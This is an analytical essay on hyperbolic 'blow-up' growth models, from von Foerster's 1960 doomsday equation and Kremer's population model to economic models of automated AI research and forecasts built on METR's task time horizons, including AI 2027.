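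The growth law had failed much earlier. It requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but in Kremer's table the rate peaks at 2.0 percent a year in the 1960s and falls to 1.8 percent in the 1980s, when the formula predicted 2.4 percent. Population was 13 percent above the curve by 1970, so the totals still seemed to fit the forecast for another two decades, and someone who checked only the totals would have noticed the failure more than twenty years late.

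Growth rates can show that a fit is failing before the predicted date arrives. On a hyperbola with k = 1, the number of years left is one divided by the growth rate, so growth of 2 percent a year puts the blow-up 50 years away. If a process follows the hyperbola, this rule gives the same date whenever it is applied. With Kremer's figures, it gives 2015 from the growth of the 1960s, 2029 from that of the 1970s, and 2040 from that of the 1980s. Today's rate of roughly 0.85 percent gives a date in the 2140s.

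### More people, more ideas, more people

Von Foerster's coalition was more of an image than a mechanism. Kremer supplied a mechanism in three steps, with A for the level of technology:

1. Output depends on technology, labour and a fixed amount of land. Because the land is fixed, output per person is A/N^(1−α), where 1 − α is land's share of output. More people mean less for each.
2. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population rises whenever income is above a certain level and falls whenever it is below. Better technology therefore ends up supporting more people at the same income. If land's share is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises the population by 3 percent.
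3. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention at no extra cost. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the percentage rate, so A grows at the rate gN, where g is research productivity per person.

Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, in percentage terms, and combining this with the third step gives

dN/dt = gN²/(1 − α).

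This is the doomsday equation with k = 1. It requires both halves of the loop. If technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, N would grow exponentially, and if technology did not improve, N would stop growing.

The model still reaches infinity in finite time under a considerably weaker assumption about technology. In step 3, each invention raises technology by a constant percentage. Kremer also considers the case in which each invention adds only a constant amount, which makes further percentage gains harder to achieve. The growth rate of population is then proportional to about N^(2/3) instead of N, and the feedback exponent falls from 2 to 1.67.

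Kremer tested the model on societies that could not share technology. Those that started with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population, as predicted. This seems to be better evidence than the fit of the curve, because it compares separate populations instead of following one population over time. Many things have risen over history, and almost any of them would correlate with a rising growth rate.

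### How the loop broke

The simple model assumes that population adjusts to new technology at once. Kremer also works out what happens if the adjustment takes time. As technological progress speeds up, births can't keep pace, so income per person starts to rise. If people have fewer children once they are rich enough, rising income eventually slows population growth. New ideas still raise output, but they make people richer instead of more numerous, so the acceleration ends.

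Even without this change, the hyperbola could not have continued for long. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the formula implied a population doubling time of five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, which is shorter than a pregnancy. Population growth has a generation time, in Toby Ord's sense, and the feedback between people and ideas does not shorten it.

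However, growth slowed because of people's choices, well before biology could force it to. Von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children", Cohen told Gibbs. The 1960 paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its level at the time. No one built it, but Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. According to Nater (2026), in *Experts*, two-thirds of the world's population live in countries where fertility is below the replacement level of 2.1 children per woman.

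A woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, foresaw this when she read about the forecast in *Time*. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes her letter, which survives in von Foerster's papers. She was pregnant in middle age, with two teenage daughters, and wrote that doctors offered only "half safe" birth control. She argued that overpopulation "would soon be regulated" if women could have only the children they wanted, a factor the equation left out. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

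When the date came, commentators agreed that the forecast had failed but disagreed about whether it had been meant as a forecast. *Science* published a retrospective by Javier Birchenall, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, credits Birchenall with recovering the paper's modelling innovation, successes and final failure, but thinks the retrospective overlooks the paper's joke. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. In Rocha's account, the aim was to show that past data cannot predict a system that adapts, and to urge people to act before limited resources regulated the population.

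MacEachern, who is less sure, doubts that von Foerster and his coauthors believed in the date but does not think their intentions can be fully known. Von Foerster never said in public that the date was a joke. When *Science* sent him a joke letter about the article, he took it for criticism and wrote a withering rebuttal, which he had to revise at the last minute. The paper's subtitle did at least say that population would approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia", a condition that failed within about ten years.

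Popular accounts mostly noted that the fear of overpopulation has given way to a fear of population decline. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) credits von Foerster with correctly assuming that ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed, and observes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about falling birth rates.

The feedback between people and ideas may have been real even though the predicted singularities did not arrive. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the fall in fertility explains why world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years, when more output led to more people, while income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. If he is right, the blow-up failed to arrive because more output stopped leading to more people,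 and a technology that could do people's work might restore the feedback.

### World output and the year 2047

Counting output instead of people should help, since output kept growing after birth rates fell. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried this in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The funder had become interested in the pattern of growth over many millennia while deciding what to support.

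Roodman's model includes random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars, which von Foerster's curve treats as errors. The growth rate of gross world product (GWP, the value of everything the world produces in a year) depends on the current level of GWP and on shocks that occur at every moment. The model is therefore a stochastic differential equation, whose solution is a spread of possible paths. Given GWP at one date, it produces a probability distribution for GWP at the next date in the record. Roodman fitted it to figures that go back to 10,000 BCE or earlier.

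The model fitted in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, makes an explosion essentially inevitable, with 2047 as the median year. It also gives even odds that the world economy will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. The median is still 2047 in Roodman (2026), a later version of the paper.

The later version reports, as evidence of a good fit, that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the predicted distributions. But if those distributions were accurate, only a fifth of observations should fall in that range. The result suggests that the predicted distributions are too wide for the recorded data, perhaps because the record of early output is smoother than early output was.

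Roodman acknowledges that the model has trouble with the stable growth of recent decades. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, find that world output since the year 700 roughly follows a curve of the form 1/(C − t)². Growth on such a curve is 2/(C − t), so by a rough calculation, a blow-up in 2047 requires growth of 3.0 percent a year in 1980 and 7.1 percent in 2019. World growth averaged about 3 percent a year around 1980, but it was still close to 3 percent in 2019. A curve of the same form with that growth rate in 2019 would reach infinity around 2086. Each further decade of steady growth would delay that date by ten years.

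Roodman does not take the infinity literally, but he thinks its implausibility is not in itself a reason to reject the approach. Adding depletable natural resources to the model removes the infinity, and an explosion can then turn into an implosion. He concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that the credible range of futures is wide. That conclusion depends much less on the fit than the year 2047 does. He also remarks that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, so the steady growth of the last century and a half most needs explaining.

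### Jumps instead of a curve

Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in the foom debate, had proposed a different reading of the same history in 2000. He described growth as a sequence of exponential modes, each with its own fixed doubling time. In round numbers, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after industry arrived. In his account, the growth rate jumps only between modes, by a factor of nearly 300 the first time and 60 the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a few weeks and three months. Growth would then be exponential at the new rate, so output would not become infinite in finite time.

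Kremer's population figures allow a rough test because most people lived near subsistence before industrialization, so output tracked population. Population grew from 5 million in 5000 BC to 170 million in the year 1, doubling every 980 years on average. It then grew to 610 million by 1700, doubling every 920 years. These rates are close to Hanson's constant rate for the farming era. Von Foerster's hyperbola implies that the average doubling time fell from about 2,800 years in the first period to about 650 in the second.

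But growth varied widely within the periods averaged. It was about 0.14 percent a year between 1000 and 500 BC, when there were 50 to 100 million people, and zero between the years 200 and 400, when there were 190 million. That fits neither a constant rate nor a rate proportional to population. The later figures support the curve. Growth was 0.23 percent a year in the half-century from 1650, then 0.33, 0.45 and 0.58 percent in the next three half-centuries, which looks more like gradual acceleration than a switch.

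Two jumps between growth modes are too few to estimate much about a third. Hanson's account matches the steady growth of recent decades, which Roodman's model does not, but it has no mechanism for predicting when the next mode should begin. A hyperbolic model always gives a date for the singularity, even when no date is warranted.

A third reading also fits, in which the hyperbola described one period of history well and its end is no more surprising than its start. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025) describe 12,000 years of population growth with one equation borrowed from the physics of disordered materials. Exponential growth, the S-curve and the hyperbolic doomsday formula are all special cases of that equation, each valid in its own period.

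The ancient figures are partly guesswork, so they cannot settle the matter. Kremer's source has 170 million people in the year 1. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million, yet it fitted his own 24 estimates to within about 7 percent, so the two sets of estimates must differ widely. Figures for ancient output are even weaker. The economist Bradford DeLong (1998) took Kremer's population series and estimated income per person before 1820 in two ways. One assumes constant or steadily growing incomes from 1500 to 1820, and the other works backwards from population growth. The two methods give similar totals, especially for early dates, but both use the same population series, so a hyperbola that fits ancient output is largely the same finding as one that fits ancient population.

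### Choosing what to count

Bellina and colleagues found hyperbolas in other records too. Two of these records are lists of milestones in the history of the universe and of life, such as the origin of the Milky Way, the Cambrian explosion and the emergence of democracy. The number of milestones per year follows 2.054/(2029 − t) for one list and 1.886/(2027 − t) for the other.

They explain these curves by supposing that new things come from combining existing ones. M things have 2^M − 1 possible combinations. If a fixed share of these succeeds in each unit of time, M grows at a rate proportional to 2^M, which is dy/dt = e^y in different units. In the version they fit to the milestones, larger combinations succeed less often, which changes only the base of the exponential. They stress that the blow-up appears only in the continuous form of the model, not when things are combined in separate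 rounds.

A simpler explanation of the milestone curves is that people remember recent events in more detail. On the curve that reaches infinity in 2029, a little under five milestones fall in each period over which the remaining time shrinks tenfold. There are about as many between a million and 100,000 years before 2029 as between 1,000 and 100 years before it. Anyone who lists a few important events from each such period will produce a hyperbola that blows up close to the date of the list, whatever the true pace of events. The fit therefore can't distinguish an approaching singularity from a bias toward recent events in the lists.

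United States patents avoid this problem because an office records them as they arrive. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of patents has grown exponentially rather than hyperbolically, at a faster rate until about 1860 and a slower rate since. The number of distinct technology codes, which classify what the patents cover, grew linearly until 1980.

The deadpan blog post *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, from early 2026, applies the method to AI and arrives at a Tuesday in 2034, with a countdown accurate to the millisecond. It uses five series:

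- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot
- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

The post fits each series with the curve k/(C − t) + c, where k and c can differ between series but all share the same singularity date C. The first attempt fails because the total error keeps shrinking as C moves further into the future, so the best-fitting date is always the latest one the search allows. This happens because a short piece of a hyperbola far from its singularity is almost a straight line, and straight lines fit most of these series well.

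The post then tests each series separately, and only the count of papers fits best at a finite date. Dropping that series sends the date back to the edge of the search range, while dropping any of the others changes nothing. Copilot's share of code has only two data points, so a curve with two free constants passes through them exactly, whatever the date. The post's author concludes that machines are improving steadily while human excitement about them is going to infinity.

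The joke's point about fitting is sound, but the first half of that conclusion doesn't follow. The post takes the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, and a straight line on a logarithmic scale is exponential growth. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so they could not blow up however fast the models improved. The choice of series and scale determines much of the result before any fitting is done. This is equally true of more serious measures, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

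The choice of curve matters as much. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive k, so the procedure can produce a late singularity or a poor fit, but never an exponential. A fairer test would also fit an exponential and an S-curve to the same points, then compare how well the three curves predict points held back from the fit. The post's margin of error, like von Foerster's five and a half years, measures only how far the date can move if the hyperbola is the right curve.

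A reader later pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong. The author corrected them and reran the fit, which gave the same date to the millisecond.

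## What do economic models say about AI that does AI research?

In Kremer's population model, ideas come from people, and growth stopped accelerating when richer people had fewer children. If a program could do research, its owner could run as many copies as the available computers allowed, so several economists have asked whether such programs would bring the acceleration back. Most of their models start from a law of idea production that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

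dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, and L is the number of researchers. In models of AI, A usually means the efficiency of the software, or how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing. The other symbols are constants:

- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only 41 percent faster, because they duplicate one another's work. Economists call this "stepping on toes", and Jones assumed that λ is at most 1.
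- β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, known as "fishing out". If β is 0, a fixed team improves technology by the same percentage every year. If it is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

With a fixed team and β above 0, the exponent on A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. For A to keep growing at a constant percentage rate, the number of researchers, L, must grow too. The growth rate of A is δL^λ A^(−β), which stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A. A then grows λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. In Thorstad's chip example, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5.

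### Programs in place of researchers

Now suppose that AI can do all the research. As Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the amount of AI labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, times the efficiency of the software, so L = CA. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

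The feedback exponent is therefore p = 1 + λ − β. If C is constant, the solution blows up exactly when λ > β, or equivalently r > 1. Better software then adds researchers fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Yudkowsky's uploads are the special case with λ = 1 and β = 0, which makes p equal to 2.

Ord writes r for the exponent p, while most other authors write r for λ/β. The difference is easy to miss because both numbers pass 1 at the same point. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, then λ/β is 2 but p is 1.25.

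### From the exponent to a date

For a power law, the wait for infinity depends on the exponent and on how fast A is growing at the start. If g is the growth rate of A when AI takes over the research, the wait is

t* = 1/((λ − β)g).

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite an estimate that better software alone doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. That is roughly sixfold a year, which makes g about 1.79 per year. The table shows what follows if research continues from that pace:

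| λ − β | Years to infinity | Years until progress is ten times as fast | Total gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 370-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2,150-fold |
| 0.1 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.01 | 56 | 50 | 10^100-fold |

A small difference between two uncertain exponents therefore determines whether the wait is two years or a lifetime. The last column may matter even more. Progress speeds up only as A^(λ−β), so when λ − β is small, software has to improve enormously before research goes much faster. If a tenfold acceleration requires a ten-billionfold gain in efficiency, efficiency could easily reach a limit first.

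The date of the blow-up depends on β as well as r. With r at 1.4, the model blows up after about 17 months if β is 1 and after 5.6 years if β is 0.25. When technology and research effort have both grown at steady rates, r can be estimated from the ratio of those rates but β cannot, so it is easier to estimate whether the model blows up than when it does.

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three areas of AI. They calculate that progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. They add up whole doublings, whereas the smooth equation gives 15 months. But a λ of 1.40 is above Jones's maximum of 1, and means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would lengthen the 15 months only to 21.

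A bigger problem is the choice of g, which assumes that research continues from today's pace, although the workforce could grow enormously when AI takes over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model produces about 500,000 tokens to do what a human researcher does in a day. If expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

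Suppose AI replaces 2,000 people, λ is 1 and β is 0.7. Research would immediately go 10,000 times as fast, and the time to blow-up would fall from 1.9 years to under two hours. A more gradual handover would avoid the sudden jump, but the calculation shows that the law fails when the workforce grows very quickly.

### Too many researchers at once

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill 2025, Epoch AI) makes the same criticism. Infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, a researcher behind OpenAI's first GPT models, could not produce infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Economists developed the law for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year, and nobody has tested it on a workforce that grows a thousandfold.

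Even if λ is below 1, enough extra researchers can still produce any speed of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. This limit depends on technology. For example, a good simulator of a robot factory would let engineers test many changes at once, while without one they would have to test some of them in sequence.

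The outcome then depends on how quickly this limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the workforce, the usual result still holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explosion in Trammell's model.

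AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records instantly. But copies of one model tend to have the same biases. Trammell suggests that even a hundred copies of Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did between them. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time to measure the point at which additional agents mostly duplicate work.

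### How large are the returns?

The best-known argument that r may be above 1 comes from Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*. They illustrate it with a single AI that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computer can run two copies. What happens next depends on how many papers the next doubling takes:

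- If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the papers needed are 2, 6 and 18. With 1, 2 and then 4 copies at work, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down.
- If each doubling takes one and a half times as many papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. Together, infinitely many of them take eight months.

Each time software doubles, the number of copies also doubles, so progress speeds up if the number of papers needed for the next doubling grows by less than a factor of two. The parameter r is the number of times software doubles each time total research doubles. In the long run, r is 0.63 in the example where progress slows down and 1.71 in the one where it speeds up.

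Progress can be fast at first even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case where r is 0.7 and software efficiency first doubles in one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year.

To estimate r before AI takes over, researchers compare past gains in software with the growth of the human effort behind them. The central estimates vary widely:

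| Area | Estimate of r | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Linear programming (an optimization method) | 1.1 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Language models | 1.9 (range 1.1 to 3.2) | Ho and Whitfill |
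| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | Epoch AI, in Eth and Davidson |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | Eth and Davidson |

The figure for algorithms in general is especially rough. It is the ratio of a typical efficiency gain, 28 percent a year, to the growth of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 percent a year.

Language models matter most here, and the whole estimated range of r for them lies above 1. Ho and Whitfill estimated it using the number of published papers on language processing as a measure of research effort. This measure leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on a technique that owes much to work in computer vision. The true r would be higher than the estimate if effort in the omitted fields grew more slowly than effort in language processing, and lower if it grew faster.

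They also measured research input using OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Staff grew at a continuous rate of about 0.85 a year and computing power at 1.3. They gave computing power two thirds of the weight because it took about two thirds of the research budget. The combined input therefore grew at about 1.15, while training efficiency improved at about 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, which is half the estimate from papers and just below the threshold.

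Another difficulty is that these estimates for AI measure how efficiently models are trained, while the number of copies depends on how efficiently a trained model runs. More efficient training can produce a smarter model from the same computers, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one smarter researcher is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the two are proportional and call this assumption potentially questionable. The assumption could make r too low, because even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius.

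Eth and Davidson adjust for such omissions by judgement. They allow up to a doubling of r for improvements made after the main training and perhaps another doubling for new capabilities, for a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lower this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more computing power every year and AI researchers in a software-only explosion would not. Each adjustment is large enough to move r across the threshold of 1, so the data give at most moderate support to a value above it.

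### Do experiments need more computers?

In the equation L = CA, computers only run AI researchers. But these researchers also need computers for experiments, and better software does not increase the number of computers. If a lack of experiments slows research, extra researchers will help less than λ implies.

Let K be the computing power for experiments. A common assumption, the Cobb–Douglas form, is that the research input is K^ε L^(1−ε), where ε is the share of research spending that goes on computing. With K fixed and L = CA, the feedback exponent becomes

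p = 1 + (1 − ε)λ − β,

so blow-up requires (1 − ε)r to be above 1. Ho and Whitfill put ε at about two thirds, which means r must exceed 3. All of their central estimates fall short of this, and only the top of the range for language models reaches it.

This form still lets researchers make up for missing experiments to some extent. Economists measure how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, firms use σ percent more computing per worker. Cobb–Douglas is the case σ = 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out the condition for the other cases:

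- If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing well enough that the original condition, λ greater than β, still applies.
- If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing puts a ceiling on research, however many researchers there are. Blow-up then requires β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers would have produced an explosion without AI in that case, which makes it implausible.

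One estimate of σ uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the firms used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate is 2.58, well above 1.

Whitfill and Wu then tried an alternative model in which research depends on the number of experiments run at close to the size of the largest models. These experiments need more computing as the largest models grow. More efficient software does not increase their number, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion, and the firms use the computing saved to build larger models. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

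We cannot tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of training computing at all four firms. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, so only the number of employees varies. They acknowledge that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. I would not put much weight on the first either, since its measure of research computing rests on the same assumption.

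Even a σ below 1 leaves room for a large acceleration. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examines a formula with a σ of about 0.83. If it gives computing and labour equal weight, research input is

(½K^(−0.2) + ½L^(−0.2))^(−5).

As L grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the input approaches 2^5 = 32 times its starting value. Unlimited superintelligent researchers would therefore speed up software progress about thirtyfold, at first fitting a year's progress into twelve days. If computing had two thirds of the weight, the maximum speedup would be less than eightfold. Once research reached its maximum speedup, progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find.

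Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to work around a shortage of computing power. They could design experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, and use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed, because small experiments may reveal little about what works at much larger scales. The Transformer, for instance, brings large gains only with plenty of computing power.

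Computing for experiments is also only one of the things that could run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) adds human labour, data, and the computing needed to train and run models.

### Tasks that resist automation

The discussion so far has assumed that AI does all the research. If people still have to do an essential part of it, Thorstad's bottleneck objection applies. Aghion, Jones and Jones build a similar idea into their model of the whole economy. As machines make some goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on those goods, and growth depends increasingly on the tasks that machines cannot do. The economist William Baumol had described the same effect in services such as live music, where productivity hardly rises.

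A bottleneck of this kind may shrink as AI improves. Let h be the share of research tasks that only people can do. If every task is essential and AI does its own share almost instantly, people can concentrate on the rest, and research goes 1/h times as fast. What follows depends on how h changes:

- If h stops falling at 1 percent, research can never go more than 100 times as fast.
- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, 1/h grows exponentially. Aghion and colleagues find steady exponential growth in the economy under this assumption.
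- If h falls because AI gets better, there is a feedback loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that each 1 percent improvement in technology shrinks h by μ percent. In the simple case here, research effort then grows as A^μ, and the solution blows up if λμ is greater than β.

The last two cases differ in the same way as the two versions of Moore's law for uploads, one tied to the calendar and the other to the work done. Nobody has good data on μ. Benchmarks of which tasks AI can do would help, but a rapid fall in h from 50 percent to 5 percent would not show that the rapid fall will continue to 0.5 percent.

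Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors whose discoveries help one another, as when better chips help software researchers and better software helps chip designers. They add a second, economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI, automating all software research and 5 percent of research elsewhere leads to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough.

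The economic loop can produce a blow-up even if people keep a large share of the work. Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, gives the condition for an economy in which capital, K, and ideas, A, help each other grow. Let m be the share of production tasks that machines do and n their share of research tasks. Let s be the percentage by which output rises when technology improves by 1 percent. Leaving out constants and the wear on machines, the equations are

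dK/dt = A^s K^m and dA/dt = K^n A^(1−β).

Neither quantity can explode without the other. But a 1 percent rise in A eventually raises K by s/(1 − m) percent, and a 1 percent rise in K eventually raises A by n/β percent. One trip round the loop multiplies the two effects, so the solution blows up if

s/(1 − m) × n/β > 1.

If s and β are both 1, the condition becomes m + n > 1, which would hold if machines did 60 percent of production tasks and half of research tasks. The result is much more explosive than Baumol's effect would suggest because in this model plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work.

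The condition comes from an example in the paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, but the proof given there contained an error. Trammell found the error and gave a correct proof. Charles Jones suspected that there was a simpler one and asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro for it in December 2025. The AI's proof replaces K with K^(1−m) and A with A^β, which removes the diminishing returns from each equation. It then shows that the new version of A eventually grows at least as fast as under a power law with an exponent above 1, so the blow-up integral is finite.

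A review by Trammell and Korinek gives less support to a software-only explosion. If machines could do all production, including building more machines, growth would rise dramatically in a wide range of models. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough without automated production.

### Must a model that predicts infinity be wrong?

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy lists the prediction of infinite output as one objection to models of explosive growth. The usual reply is that a model can be accurate over a limited range, as Ord argues for hyperbolas in general. Davidson's discussion of growth theory suggests another reply, that models of exponential growth have problems too. Most models that try to explain growth produce exponential growth only if some parameter has an exact value. If the value is slightly higher, output becomes infinite in finite time, and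 if it is slightly lower, growth fades away.

Jones's 1995 law avoids this by letting the number of researchers grow exponentially with the population, but the United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply this century. Pietro Peretto's model gives exponential growth without requiring a parameter to have an exact value, because new firms keep spreading research spending more thinly. But if a law banned new firms, output in that model would reach infinity in finite time. Rejecting every model in which output can become infinite would leave few explanations of ordinary growth.

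The reply leaves open how far an explosion would go. r must fall to zero as software approaches the limit of what it can do on a given computer, and progress stops accelerating once r drops below 1. Eth and Davidson see no reason for this limit to be only slightly above human-level AI. They note that training such an AI will probably take far more computation than a human brain performs before adulthood, which leaves room for more efficient learning.

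People also use these models to forecast gains that are far short of infinite. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one. If software improves sixfold a year, three years of progress is a 216-fold gain, or almost eight doublings. Whether r can stay high enough for eight doublings is a much narrower question than whether it can do so forever, and past software data have some bearing on it because they cover gains of a similar size.

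## How do current AI forecasts use curves that blow up, and what do the data show?

Many recent forecasts extrapolate the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete, a quantity that the economists' models leave out. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced this measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The AI usually works several times faster.

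METR calculates the horizon in three steps:

1. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed.
2. It runs the AI system six times on each task.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time on the horizontal axis. The curve has the form P = 1/(1 + (T/H)^b), where P is the chance of success on a task of length T, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. P is one half when T equals H, so H is the horizon.

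Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. When it came out, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform*.

In January 2026, METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated many of the horizons. The table combines results from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) with later measurements.

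| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 6 minutes | 2.8 to 12.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
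| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | unreliable |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the figure for Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. More capable models have come out since, but METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled every 196 days on average. The doubling time is 131 days if we count only models since 2023, and 89 days if we count only those since 2024. At the 89-day rate, the longest horizon grows about seventeenfold a year.

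### Each doubling 10 percent shorter

The best-known forecast to use these data is AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its timelines model, by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimates when there will be a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming of a leading company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. One of the model's two methods extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for such a system.

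The model runs many simulations, each using either an exponential trend or a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. A little under half of the runs are superexponential. The model also speeds up research as AI begins to help with it, so even the exponential runs accelerate.

Suppose the first doubling takes 4 months. The next takes 3.6 months, the one after that 3.24, and the first n doublings together take

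4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks to zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If the horizon is H0 at the start, a smooth curve through these points is

H = H0/(1 − t/40)^6.58, with t in months.

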